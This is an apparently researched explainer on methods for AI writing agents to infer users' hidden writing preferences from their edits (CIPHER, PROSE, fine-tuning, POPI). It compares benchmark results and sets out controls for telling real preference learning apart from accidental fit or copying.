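A writing agent can get a high component match score by imitating earlier texts, without identifying the user's preference. If the user's last story was about a zoo, the agent can reuse its opening, jokes and closing question in a story about a penguin chick. Tests therefore need tasks with nothing suitable to copy. They also need tasks where the preference shouldn't apply. *BenchPreS* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses a preference where it should and how often it uses one where it shouldn't. An agent that wrote both the user's stories and their letter to the tax office as fairy tales would do well on the first measure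 and badly on the second.

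## How well do methods recover hidden writing preferences?

Published methods bring an agent's texts much closer to what the simulated user wants, but their written descriptions of the user's preferences are vague and incomplete. The two best-known methods are CIPHER, which Gao and colleagues tested with GPT-4 in 2024, and PROSE, which Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested with GPT-4o and three other models. Current models may score much higher than these did.

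### How CIPHER works

CIPHER keeps a list of the documents it has handled, each with a short description of what the user seemed to want.

1. CIPHER retrieves. It looks up the one or five past documents that are most similar to the article.
2. It merges. If it looked up five documents, GPT-4 reduces their descriptions to one short phrase that covers what most of them have in common. If it looked up one, it reuses that description unchanged.
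3. It writes. GPT-4 receives the article and the phrase, and summarises the article in that style.
4. It explains the edits. GPT-4 compares its draft with the user's version and describes the user's preference in a new phrase, which CIPHER saves with the article. If the user changed little or nothing, CIPHER saves the phrase from step 2 instead.

CIPHER never stores the drafts or the corrections, only the descriptions and the numbers it uses to compare documents.

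Step 4 prompts GPT-4 to give the user's "generic preference" in "a short phrase" and to recommend only preferences "that are widely used". This makes GPT-4 less likely to report unusual preferences, such as a liking for ampersands. The prompt also leaves out the phrase used to write the draft. If that phrase was partly right and made the draft a children's story, the user will keep the storytelling and fix something else. The new phrase may then describe only the fix.

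### What CIPHER achieved with GPT-4

The table shows the total edit cost over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs, and the number of tokens GPT-4 read and wrote in those rounds. Both versions of CIPHER look up five documents, but one uses MPNET to compare them and the other uses BERT.

| Agent | Edit cost, summaries | Edit cost, emails | Model tokens, summaries | Model tokens, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
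| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 | 150,000 | 165,000 |
| Imitation of five past edits | 38,560 | 32,405 | 800,000 | 1,212,000 |
| Inference from five past edits while writing | 40,747 | 24,292 | 682,000 | 847,000 |
| CIPHER with MPNET | 32,974 | 10,058 | 300,000 | 209,000 |
| CIPHER with BERT | 35,811 | 8,391 | 303,000 | 222,000 |
| Oracle | 6,573 | 1,851 | 167,000 | 162,000 |

Gao and colleagues report that CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, but these figures come from different versions of the method. The MPNET version reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 68% for emails, while the BERT version reduced it by about 26% and 73%. The email results varied a lot between runs, so they don't show that BERT is better for emails.

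CIPHER's preference accuracy on summaries was 48% to 57%. The agent in the third row of the table used the same model and also looked up five similar documents, but it reached only 23%. It had to work out what the user wanted from five drafts and their corrections, and write the new summary in the same reply. CIPHER explains each edit separately, soon after the user makes it, which seems to be much easier for GPT-4 than finding the pattern in five edits at once.

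The share of drafts that the user accepted without changes rose only slightly over the 200 rounds. CIPHER therefore also reduced the rewriting needed on drafts that the user did change.

On emails, CIPHER needed 27% to 35% more tokens than the agent that learned nothing, and on summaries it needed twice as many. Gao and colleagues describe this extra use as small, which is fair for emails but not for summaries. For every token of editing that CIPHER saved, GPT-4 processed about ten extra tokens on summaries and two or three on emails. Imitation used far more tokens because every prompt contained five complete drafts and five complete corrections.

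### What CIPHER wrote about the children's summaries

Gao and colleagues print three of CIPHER's descriptions for each source of documents, picked at random from the beginning, middle and end of the 200 rounds. Here are the three for news articles, marked by hand against the six components of the hidden preference:

| Component | Round 22 | Round 115 | Round 192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted to young children | Partly ("simplified language") | Yes ("childlike") | Partly ("simplified") |
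| Storytelling | Yes ("fairy tale") | Yes | Yes |
| Short sentences | No | No | No |
| Playful language | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interactive | Yes ("rhetorical questions") | No | No |
| Positive | No | No | No |

Between rounds 22 and 192, the agent saw about 34 more news articles and the user's response to each. It added the playful language to its description of the user's preferences and dropped the questions, and it never included the short sentences or the positive tone. Three descriptions are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that the description was becoming more complete.

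The merging step may be one reason. Gao and colleagues found that the merged phrase tends to be more general than the descriptions it comes from. For example, if some descriptions mention a "second-person narrative" and others only a "narrative", GPT-4 often drops the second person. When the user then accepts the draft, CIPHER saves the merged phrase and later merges it with other descriptions. A detail lost this way is unlikely to return until the user makes an edit that reveals it again.

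Gao and colleagues also examined the failures on summaries by hand. The most common fault was in step 4, where GPT-4 explains the edits. For news articles and Reddit posts, its explanations were usually incomplete rather than wrong, and for news it tended to settle on the word "whimsical". It had trouble with subtle components such as "positive", "immersive" and "inquisitive", and sometimes missed one that was clear from the edits. For film reviews, where the user wanted questions and answers, it occasionally inferred only that the user liked a consistent format.

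Looking up the wrong kind of document mattered less, because merging five descriptions usually removes a single wrong one. But some of these errors may have lasted. For abstracts of scientific papers, the user wanted tweets with emojis. CIPHER's descriptions in rounds 20, 111 and 193 all include emojis, but also bullet points, which this user wanted only for Wikipedia pages. A description for a Wikipedia page may have entered the merge early on. GPT-4 would then have written its drafts in bullet points, and the user may have kept that format, as in the hot dog example.

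### PROSE's two additions

PROSE was designed for texts that the user writes from scratch. Like CIPHER, it retrieves earlier preferences, merges them and writes a draft, but the two methods differ in what they do next.

The first addition is repeated refinement. Suppose the user wants PLUME's version of the children's summaries, with steps, a simile, ampersands and the style of a children's book. The agent writes a plain summary of the penguin article, compares it with the user's and notes that the user writes stories for children. It then rewrites the summary to follow this note. Both texts are now children's stories, so the remaining differences are easier to spot. The agent adds a note that the user writes "&" for "and". It continues until its text matches the user's, its notes stop changing or it has made five revisions. CIPHER saves its explanation without checking whether following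 it would produce text like the user's.

The second addition is a check against the user's other texts. PROSE splits every version of the description into components and has the model score how well up to three earlier texts support each one, from −2 to +2. It deletes components whose average score falls below a threshold. If the agent had noted "set the story in a cold place" after the penguin article, the user's budget story would not support that component, and PROSE would probably delete it.

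Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested PROSE on PLUME, with five texts from each user. These are the component match scores, averaged over both tasks and four models, with the share of the gap between the no-preference baseline and the oracle that each method closed:

| Agent | Component match | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| No-preference baseline | −1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER, using one earlier preference | 0.14 | 40% |
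| CIPHER's procedure with PROSE's prompts | 0.74 | 61% |
| PROSE without the check | 1.02 | 71% |
| PROSE | 1.07 | 73% |
| Imitation of the user's earlier texts | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE plus imitation | 1.49 | 88% |
| Oracle | 1.83 | 100% |

PROSE leads CIPHER by 33 percentage points, but the third row shows that about 21 of them come from better prompts. The agent in that row uses PROSE's prompts but, like CIPHER, makes a single inference and checks nothing. The two additions account for the other 12 points. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge the effect of the prompts. CIPHER's instruction to answer in a short phrase may explain much of this effect. In PLUME, its descriptions averaged between 49 and 149 characters, depending on the model and version, compared with between 306 and 412 when the same procedure used PROSE's prompts.

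Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also measured how much each part of the refinement contributed. Showing the agent its own draft beside the user's text closed 4 points more of the gap than showing it the user's text alone. Letting it revise the description several times, while still looking at the first draft, added 8 points. Writing a new draft after each revision, the most distinctive part of the method, added only 3. The check against other texts added less than 2, which is within the uncertainty in the scores.

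Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also found that sorting the components by length before merging them lowered performance by 11% compared with keeping the order in which the model had listed them.

#### Description or imitation?

On average, an agent that simply imitated the user's earlier texts did better than PROSE. The averages hide a difference between the models, however. The table gives the share of the gap that each method closed with each model, calculated from the scores for summaries and emails:

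| Model | CIPHER, using one earlier preference | PROSE | Imitation | PROSE plus imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 59% | 85% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 74% | 84% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46% | 78% | 85% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 83% | 82% | 91% |

The models are in order of their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Imitation worked about equally well with all of them, but PROSE improved steadily and matched imitation on GPT-4o. Describing a style takes more ability than copying it, which even a small model can do. If this trend continued with later models, PROSE would now be ahead of imitation, but four models are too few to predict that with confidence. CIPHER didn't follow the pattern, perhaps because its prompt allows only a short phrase, so a better model gains little.

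Imitation did best where the preference had a strong structure, such as the style of a tweet, while PROSE did best where the agent had to understand a tone, such as "be sharply critical". This may be why combining the two approaches helped every model except the smallest.

The descriptions were much less successful than the texts. For both PROSE and CIPHER, their preference similarity averaged about 1.5 out of 4, between "slightly" and "moderately" similar. The model again made a large difference, with PROSE's average rising from 0.90 with the smallest model to 1.91 with GPT-4o.

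PROSE used about six times as many tokens during learning as the single-inference version with the same prompts. Once it has a description, its prompts are about a tenth as long as those for imitation, which must include the user's texts every time. The extra tokens used in learning are therefore easier to justify for a user who asks for summaries every day than for one who needs five.

#### PROSE on the older benchmark

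Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reran PRELUDE with agents that knew the source of each document. On summaries, the average edit distance was 108 for the no-preference baseline, 34 for CIPHER with five earlier preferences, 9 for PROSE and 1 for the oracle. CIPHER therefore closed 69% of the gap between the baseline and the oracle, and PROSE closed 92%. On emails, CIPHER with one earlier preference did slightly better than PROSE.

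In the original experiment, CIPHER had to infer which kind of document it had, and it closed only 37% of the gap on summaries. This suggests that identifying the document type was a larger part of its difficulty than Gao and colleagues' review of the failures implies. The comparison is rough, though, because the two experiments also differed in other ways and CIPHER's results in the rerun varied widely.

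Imitation reduced editing by 20% in the original experiment, but in the rerun its average edit distance was 104, hardly better than learning nothing. This discrepancy is so large that the rerun is a poor basis for judging imitation.

### Fine-tuning a model on edits

CIPHER and PROSE change only the prompt. Misra and colleagues instead fine-tuned the agent, training the model itself further on a large collection of drafts and edits. The agent was Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 32B simulated the user, with preferences adapted from PRELUDE.

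The experiments used two kinds of simulated user. A strong user applies every component of the hidden preference in every edit. A weak user applies only some of them, chosen at random each time. With the children's preference, a weak user might turn one summary into a story but leave its long sentences, then shorten the sentences of the next summary without making it a story. The same ideal text would fully satisfy both users, but the weak user's edits usually don't match it.

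Misra and colleagues compared four ways of learning from the edits:

- Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce the edited text.
- Preference-based training teaches it to favour the edited text over the draft. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for learning from pairs of texts.
- Combined training does both at once, by adding the two training objectives together with a weight on the supervised one.
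- Switching keeps the three models that result from the other methods and chooses one of them in each round of the test.

The switching rule has to balance using the model that has done best so far against trying the others. After using each model once, it picks the one with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α × √(log t / N)

where t is the number of the round, N is how often the rule has used that model, and α sets how much to explore. A model that the rule has rarely used has a small N, so more is subtracted from its cost and it gets another chance.

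The training data contained 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails from one kind of user. The test had 200 documents and always used a strong user. The table shows the average edit cost divided by the length of the agent's text. This ratio can exceed 1 if the user's version is longer than the agent's.

| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
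|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference-based | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Supervised training on summaries worked fairly well with a strong user's edits and hardly at all with a weak user's, as Misra and colleagues had predicted. A model that imitates half-finished edits learns to write half-finished texts, whereas preference-based training requires only that each edit be an improvement. Preference-based training did better than supervised training on the weak user's summaries, but on the strong user's summaries it was worse than no training. This may be partly because the models with preference-based or combined training tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off the repetition before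 scoring.

Combined training was by far the best on summaries, where it reduced editing by 78% with a strong user's edits and 62% with a weak user's. But it barely reduced editing on emails with a weak user's edits, where preference-based training alone was best. Misra and colleagues favour switching because its worst shortfall from the best method was the smallest, at 0.159 compared with 0.161 for combined training. Both figures varied between runs by more than this difference, so the two methods are about equally safe on this evidence.

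#### A different model as the user

An agent trained on one model's edits might learn that model's editing patterns instead of the preference. To check for this, Misra and colleagues replaced the user in the test with Llama 3.3 70B, without retraining the agents.

| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
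|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Supervised | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Preference-based | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Combined | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Switching | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The new user edits every agent's work less, including the untrained agent's, so the relative improvement is a better guide. For summaries and a strong user's edits, combined training again reduced editing by 78%, which suggests that the agent had learned more than just one model's choice of words. However, the new user had the same hidden preferences as the old one, so this doesn't show that the agent could adapt to someone with different tastes.

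The number of edits is a serious limitation, because hardly anyone will correct 20,000 summaries, whereas PROSE worked with five texts per user and CIPHER with 200 rounds. The method of Misra and colleagues is therefore more realistic for a group with shared preferences, such as the staff of a newsroom that writes for children. They allow for data from many users as well as from one.

The fine-tuned agents also don't write down a preference, so their texts are the only evidence of what they have learned. Some of the printed failures look like confusion between situations, and the agent seems to have learned the styles better than when to use them. In one failure, the user wanted emojis and foreshadowing but got a list of questions and answers. In another, the user wanted questions and answers but got ordinary paragraphs.

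### Training a model to describe users

A model might learn to write better descriptions than PROSE's, which had low similarity scores. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to summarise a user's preferences from a few examples of their choices between two answers. A second model then follows the summary. The training reward depends on how much the summary helps the second model tell the answers the user preferred from the ones they rejected.

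One of their tests resembles the children's case. Each simulated user is assigned a preference for scientific explanations at one of five levels, from child to expert, and the tested model receives only four of the user's choices. The judge, GPT-4o, is given the true level and compares each personalised answer with one that the tested model wrote without any information about the user. A win rate of 50% means personalisation made no difference.

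| Information about the user | Average length in tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The four choices themselves | 3,175 | 49% |
| Summary before training | 536 | 47% |
| Short summary before training | 79 | 48% |
| Summary after training | 53 | 64% |

The third row shows that brevity alone didn't produce the improvement. For one user at the child level, the trained model's summary specified "child-centric language and simple definitions", while the summaries before training were long and much the same for every user.

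The trained summaries also worked with eight other models not used in training. Their win rate averaged 71%, against 63% for the four choices themselves. But the choices did better than the summary with DeepSeek-R1 (79% against 71%), and the two were about equal with Claude Sonnet 4. A capable model may be able to infer the level from the choices without a summary.

The method did much worse on users with detailed personalities. Each user's eight choices covered many topics and often had little to do with the traits that the judge looked for. The win rate averaged 53% across the same eight models. With Claude Sonnet 4 it was 38%, so the summary did more harm than good for that model.

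Chen and colleagues score the answers but not the summaries, so it isn't clear how often the trained model identifies the user's level. This would be easy to measure with only five levels, and it matters because a summary can be useful to one particular model without being a good description of the user. In another of their experiments, they trained both models in alternation, using a smaller Llama model, and the summaries grew to about 2,000 tokens. When following these summaries, the writing model trained alongside them won 55% of comparisons, but the original, untrained one won only 17%.

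Details can disappear as a description of a user's preferences is updated, a problem CIPHER had with the children's summaries. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) address this in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*. Their model, AlignXplore+, reads the old description and the user's latest choices, then writes a new description. In training, a description earns a reward if it helps another model predict the user's next choice, and a further reward if the updated descriptions based on it also predict well. A description that drops a useful detail too early should therefore score worse. The model has 8 billion parameters and averaged 75.1% over nine benchmarks, 4.2 points more than the larger GPT-OSS-20B. The benchmarks cover recommending items, choosing answers and writing them, but the reward again measures prediction, not agreement with a known preference.

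### Are there results for current models?

There seems to be no published run of the PRELUDE or PLUME benchmarks with a model released in 2026, and POPI and AlignXplore+ don't appear to have been tested on either one. Studies that use these benchmarks still rely on older models. In a simulation Gröner and Chiou published in June 2026, for example, GPT-4o was both the agent and the user. After one round, both learning methods they tested beat the agent that learned nothing, but neither improved significantly between the second round and the last. For summaries aimed at managers, learning hardly helped, because GPT-4o's ordinary summaries already matched its own assumptions about what managers want.

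*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (July 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on PLUME's preferences without hiding them. For each component of a preference, the method takes the difference between the model's average internal activity on texts with and without that feature, and adds it to the model's activity as it writes. A step-by-step structure was among the easiest components to produce, and rhyme and the style of a tweet or a screenplay were among the hardest. Whichever way the study combined components, each one became weaker as more were added, up to the four that a PLUME user has.

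## How can a text fit a preference that the model never identified?

A text can fit a user's preference by accident for several reasons. The preference may describe what the model writes anyway, or different users may want much the same thing. The user may accept a text that meets only part of the preference. The model may also copy the user's earlier texts without working out which of their features matter, or make a lucky guess from a stereotype, such as the idea that parents like cheerful texts.

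### The preference matches the model's default

Almost any model will satisfy a user who wants clear, polite emails, whether or not it has learned anything about them. The gap in component match between the no-preference baseline and the oracle shows how much knowing the preference can add. These are the gaps calculated from the scores that Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report:

| | PRELUDE | PLUME |
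|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1.57 − 0.86 = 0.71 | 1.95 − (−0.91) = 2.86 |
| Summaries | 1.62 − (−0.74) = 2.36 | 1.71 − (−1.09) = 2.80 |

The paper's text gives slightly different gaps (0.62 and 2.91 for emails), but the comparison has the same result. An agent gains little from learning PRELUDE's email preferences because some of them describe ordinary emails. One is for emails that are structured, respectful and to the point, with a professional greeting and closing, which is how most assistants write emails unprompted. For the same kind of email, PLUME's user wants emojis, long flowing sentences and a highly inquisitive tone, a combination that an agent is unlikely to produce by chance.

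A default style can also suit a whole audience, as GPT-4o's ordinary summaries suited the "managers and CEOs" in Gröner and Chiou's simulation. The instructions said that these readers get hundreds of memos a day and must be able to take in all the facts within 30 seconds. An agent that had worked out that it was writing for managers would have scored about the same as one that had not. GPT-4o also played the managers, but people in the same study also rated the drafts about 23 points out of 100 more suitable for managers than for children.

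### Different users want similar things

If two users' preferences share components, an agent can mistake one user for the other and still please both. This would explain how CIPHER greatly reduced editing on PRELUDE's emails even though it mostly used notes from the wrong situations.

Edit cost and preference accuracy are also oddly related across the four versions of CIPHER that Gao and colleagues tested on emails. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over three runs.

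| Version of CIPHER | Edit cost | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five past emails, BERT | 8,391 ± 3,038 | 0.363 ± 0.075 |
| Five past emails, MPNET | 10,058 ± 1,709 | 0.467 ± 0.081 |
| One past email, MPNET | 10,781 ± 1,711 | 0.435 ± 0.084 |
| One past email, BERT | 12,634 ± 4,868 | 0.487 ± 0.125 |

The least accurate version needed the least editing, and the most accurate version needed the most. On summaries, too, the most accurate version (0.565) needed the most editing (37,637 tokens). The opposite pattern would be more likely if CIPHER's texts fitted because it had identified the preferences.

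The merging step could explain this. When the five emails come from several situations, the merged note might be something like "polite and concise", which partly suits every situation without being close to any one preference.

However, the mismatch alone doesn't prove that CIPHER succeeded by accident. The top and bottom versions differ by 4,243 tokens in cost and 12 percentage points in accuracy. With three independent runs each, the standard errors of these differences would be about 3,300 tokens and 8 points, so chance could have produced both. Some rounds counted as wrong may also have had a partly correct note. Finally, both figures are totals for 200 rounds, whereas accidental success requires a wrong note and a good text in the same round.

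Gao and colleagues don't report the edit cost separately for rounds with right and wrong notes, but it is possible to make a rough estimate. Suppose that a correct note reduced the editing to the oracle's level and a wrong note didn't help at all. If *a* is the preference accuracy, the total would be

expected cost = *a* × oracle's cost + (1 − *a*) × cost without learning

The table compares this with the actual cost for the version of CIPHER that did best on each task:

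| | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy | 0.478 | 0.363 |
| Expected cost if only correct notes helped | 28,300 | 20,500 |
| Actual cost | 32,974 | 8,391 |

On summaries, CIPHER did somewhat worse than the estimate, so correct notes are enough to explain its success. On emails, it needed less than half the expected editing. Even if the emails written from correct notes had needed no edits, the other emails would have averaged at most 66 tokens of edits, compared with 156 for the agent that learned nothing. The comparison assumes that the wrong notes didn't fall mainly on emails that needed little editing anyway. If that is right, many notes counted as wrong still helped, either because they were partly correct or because they described another situation with a similar preference. Scoring each component of the notes separately would help distinguish these explanations.

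### The user accepts a partial fit

PRELUDE's user accepts or rejects each text as a whole, so the result depends on how much of the preference the user insists on. Suppose that an agent has learned nothing, and that each of its summaries has an even chance of showing each of the six components of the children's preference, independently of the others. A user who insists on all six would accept one summary in 64, while a user who is content with at least four would accept 22 in 64, or 34%. These odds are invented, but they illustrate how much more often a lenient user can accept a text that fits the preference by chance.

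The rerun of PRELUDE by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues shows some sign of such leniency. On emails, CIPHER with one earlier preference reduced the average edit distance by 75%, from 48 tokens to 12. Its component match rose only from 0.86 to 1.04, closing a quarter of the gap to the oracle's score. The user had mostly stopped editing, although the judge found little more of the preference in the emails than before. The edit distances varied widely between runs, but PROSE and the other version of CIPHER had similar results. On summaries, where the default is further from what the user wants, the two measures agreed more closely. PROSE reduced the edit distance by 91% and closed 81% of the gap in component match.

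An unedited text is even more ambiguous when the editor is a person. Gröner and Chiou point out that a participant might have left a summary unedited because it was good or because they made little effort. An LLM judge may not be able to tell which, since the judges that Balepur and colleagues tested couldn't predict which outputs real users had liked.

A researcher can check for leniency by scoring the accepted texts on each component of the preference separately. If the user keeps accepting children's summaries with 20-word sentences, acceptance is no evidence that the agent has identified the preference for short sentences.

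### The agent copies what it sees

PLUME makes it fairly easy for an agent to do well by imitating the user's earlier texts. All four components are meant to be prominent in every text, so an agent that copies everything prominent will copy all four without having to work out that the ampersands are a preference and the talking penguin is not.

One way to detect copying is to compare tasks where the examples contain something suitable to copy with tasks where they don't. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, using a simpler task than writing. Their model assigned a news article to one of 15 categories, such as politics or sport, using six earlier articles from the same user's history. They trained three copies of a small module that compresses this history for a fixed language model, Qwen2.5-3B, and tested them on 1,605 articles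 from 323 users.

Seeing the user's history raised accuracy by 9.7 percentage points when at least one of the six earlier articles was in the right category, and lowered it by 0.7 points when none was. The researchers also replaced the articles with only their category labels. Giving the model the user's own labels instead of a random user's improved accuracy by 8.7 points, which is 86% of the difference that the full articles made. The model was therefore mostly picking up which subjects the user's articles tended to cover, which is real information about the user but much less than an understanding of their taste. It did more than choose the most common category in the history, because that rule would have been right only 44% of the time.

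A similar split would work for the children's summaries. A researcher could compare the agent's score on animal stories, when the user has already written several, with its score on its first article about an election. A large drop would suggest that the agent had been borrowing from the earlier stories, although an election is also harder to explain to a child. The oracle's scores on the same articles would show how much of the drop was due to this difficulty.

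### The preference is right but the text is poor

A text can also need editing when the model knows the user's preference. An oracle is given the true preference, so any edits to its texts must have another cause. In the original PRELUDE experiment, the oracle's summaries needed an average of 33 tokens of edits each, and its emails needed nine. These figures are 14% and 6% of the editing needed without learning.

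To find out whether the agent wrote badly or the user edited inconsistently, a researcher could have the simulated user write a summary, then show it to that user as if the agent had written it. If the user rejects its own summary, the user is inconsistent. If it accepts its own summary but keeps editing the oracle's summaries, the agent's writing is more likely to be the problem.

In the rerun, which used GPT-4o as the user, the oracle's summaries needed only about one token of edits each. Most of the 33 tokens of edits in the first experiment were therefore probably due to the models or prompts, not to preferences that no text could satisfy. But the judge gave the rerun's summaries an average component match of only 1.62 out of 2, so the new user may also have been easier to please.

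Judging an agent only by its texts underestimates it when it identifies a preference but writes a poor text, and overestimates it when it writes a good text by accident. These errors can cancel out in an average. For example, an agent that identifies half of the preferences may write good texts in half of the rounds, even if many of the good texts come from wrong notes and many of the poor ones from correct notes.

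### Controls

No single control covers all four causes. The table lists the most useful controls and what a researcher can conclude if the agent still does well under each.

| Control | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the agent with the no-preference baseline and the oracle | The default fitted just as well | Overlap, a lenient user, copying |
| Choose components unlike the default | The default fitted, provided the baseline's score is low | Overlap between users, copying |
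| Score each text against other users' preferences | The text would have suited anyone | Copying |
| Remove or swap the inferred preference | The text didn't depend on the note | Whether the note is correct |
| Give the agent new tasks for the same user | The agent can only reuse earlier texts | Other preferences that predict the same results |

The first two tests are already part of PLUME. They take little effort and should come first, because the others don't reveal much if the baseline scores almost as well as the oracle.

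#### Scoring texts against other users' preferences

For this control, the agent summarises the same article for several users, and the judge scores every summary against every user's preference. If the articles differed, some of the differences in score might come from the subject. The following component match scores are invented:

| Summary written for a user who wants | Scored for "children's story" | Scored for "brief bullet points" | Scored for "clear and concise" |
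|---|---|---|---|
| A children's story | **1.5** | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| Brief bullet points | −1.4 | **1.6** | 1.5 |
| Clear and concise text | −1.1 | 0.3 | **1.6** |
| No preference (baseline) | −1.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The scores in bold are almost equal, but their leads over the other scores in the same column differ widely. The children's story scores 2.6 points more than the next-best summary for the same preference, and the bullet points lead by 1.3 points. The clear and concise summary leads by only 0.1, because the bullet points and the baseline are also clear and concise. A normal evaluation would report only the bold scores, so the agent would seem to have served all three users well.

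The agent may still have identified the third user's preference, but this test can't show it. A researcher would have to look at the agent's note or give that user a more distinctive preference.

Comparing scores within a column is better than comparing them within a row, because all the scores in a column refer to the same preference, so an easy preference raises them all equally. In a row, the bullet-point summary's 1.5 for "clear and concise" might mean that the agent had mixed up the two users or only that this preference is easy to satisfy. The comparison also needs to use the highest other score rather than the average, because with twenty users, one near-identical preference would hardly affect the average, even though the agent is most likely to confuse that preference with the right one.

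Cross-scoring doesn't detect copying. An agent that imitates each user's earlier texts will produce a different style for each user and do well on this test.

#### Removing or swapping the preference

A researcher can also leave the user and the article alone and change what the agent knows. Removing the agent's note shows whether the note helps. Replacing it with another user's note is meant to show whether it helps because it is about this user. Romanova and colleagues found that the usual way of doing this, which is to use a random other user, can be very misleading. The table shows how accurately their model categorised articles with different histories:

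| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Articles by several other users, matched on category and similarity | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, with the history hidden only during the test | 74.5% |
| None, with a model trained without histories | 77.1% |

A model given the user's own history is only 2.3 points more accurate than a model that has never had a history. Giving the model a random user's history instead lowers accuracy by 10.1 points, but 7.9 of those points come from the harm done by irrelevant articles, so the fall overstates how much the model benefits from knowing who the user is. Hiding the history from a model that has learned to rely on it also exaggerates the benefit, putting it at 4.8 points.

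The fall is smaller when the replacement is more similar to what it replaces. It is 3.6 points with a similar user's history and 0.9 points with the matched articles. The researchers then trained the model on half of the users and tested it on the other half. For these new users, their own history was better than a similar user's by only 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2, so it may have had no advantage. The difference was 3.2 points for users in the training data, possibly because the model had learned to recognise them.

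The result was even clearer in a small trial on tagging films, which used a single training run. The model was right 50.0% of the time with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's and 45.1% with the history hidden. The similar user's history helped about as much as the user's own. A history can be useful simply because it contains worked examples of the task.

In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction when they select which of a user's past records to put in a prompt. Across six tasks, including writing headlines and paraphrasing tweets, they measured how much the records increased the probability that the model gave to the user's real answer or text. The user's own records increased the average log-probability of that answer or text by 0.041 per token. Records from other users, matched on content, increased it by 0.024, so 59% of the benefit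 didn't depend on whose records they were. When the whole profile was swapped for another user's, the increase was only 0.005. Output quality changed much less. On an index where the user's own records score 100, the matched records scored 99.1 and the swapped profile 98.0, so an evaluation based only on the outputs could easily have missed the difference.

The choice of replacement doesn't always change the conclusion. In *PRIME* (2025), Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang replaced the user's profile with that of another user who was very similar, fairly similar, average or dissimilar. Every score fell, even with the most similar user, and they conclude that the model responds to the individual's history and not just to popular opinion. But they had only 41 users to choose from, so the most similar one may still have written about different subjects. Some designs deal with this by changing the subject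 and the user separately. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), for example, varies the user's profile independently of the conversation before the question.

In the children's case, replacing the agent's note with "brief bullet points" would ruin the summary, but that would show only that the agent follows its notes. A better replacement would be a note about someone who wants funny stories for ten-year-olds. If summaries written from that note fit the first user just as well, the agent's knowledge of the younger age group made no measurable difference.

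Even a large drop after a swap doesn't show that the original note was correct. A note such as "Likes brief, cheerful texts" could affect every summary the agent writes and still be wrong about what the user wants.

#### New tasks for the same user

The remaining control is to test the agent on new tasks, preferably ones for which different explanations of its success predict different results. Li and colleagues apply this idea in their September 2026 study of what an agent's behaviour reveals about the information it holds on a user. Their study is about privacy, but the same reasoning can be used to test an agent that imitates examples and never states a preference.

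Li and colleagues start with a choice that the request left open. If someone asks for a restaurant without mentioning a diet and the agent suggests only vegetarian ones, the agent may have stored the information that the user is vegetarian. If the request had mentioned vegetarian food, the same choice would not be evidence of a stored preference. They then repeat the request to check whether the choice was a one-off. The agent might still favour those restaurants for some other reason, so the stronger test is a different task, such as ordering catering, that also leaves the diet open. They accept a claim only if the agent's choices support it and none contradicts it.

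This rule would also suit the children's summaries. If the user asks for something to read to a nursery class, simple words in the summary are no evidence of what the agent has learned. To show that it has learned the preference, the agent has to use simple words when the request doesn't mention an audience, and it has to do so when summarising a budget report as well as an article about penguins.

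Li and colleagues tested their method on four benchmarks. They scored how well the inferred claims matched the information the agent held, using a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, and the average was 0.619. They then used the claims to predict the agent's behaviour on three new tasks for each case. The average score for these predictions was only 0.289. The best competing methods scored 0.100 and 0.147.

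More accurate claims about an agent don't always predict its behaviour better. On one benchmark the claims were more accurate than on another but predicted less of the agent's behaviour, because a correct claim may be irrelevant to the next task. On one commercial service, two methods were almost equally good at predicting which option the agent would choose, but one scored two and a half times as high as the other at identifying the information behind the choice. A researcher who looked only at the predictions would have missed this difference. Similarly, a text can fit a preference by accident, so the fit alone doesn't show that the model identified the preference.

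The choice of tasks mattered more than the number. On a smaller, balanced set of cases, the text of the agent's first response was almost useless alone (a score of 0.003). About 15 further tasks in a fixed order raised the score to 0.281. About the same number raised it to 0.651 when Li and colleagues chose each task to resolve the remaining uncertainty. In the same way, one article about a court case would probably resolve more uncertainty about the children's preference than another ten animal stories.

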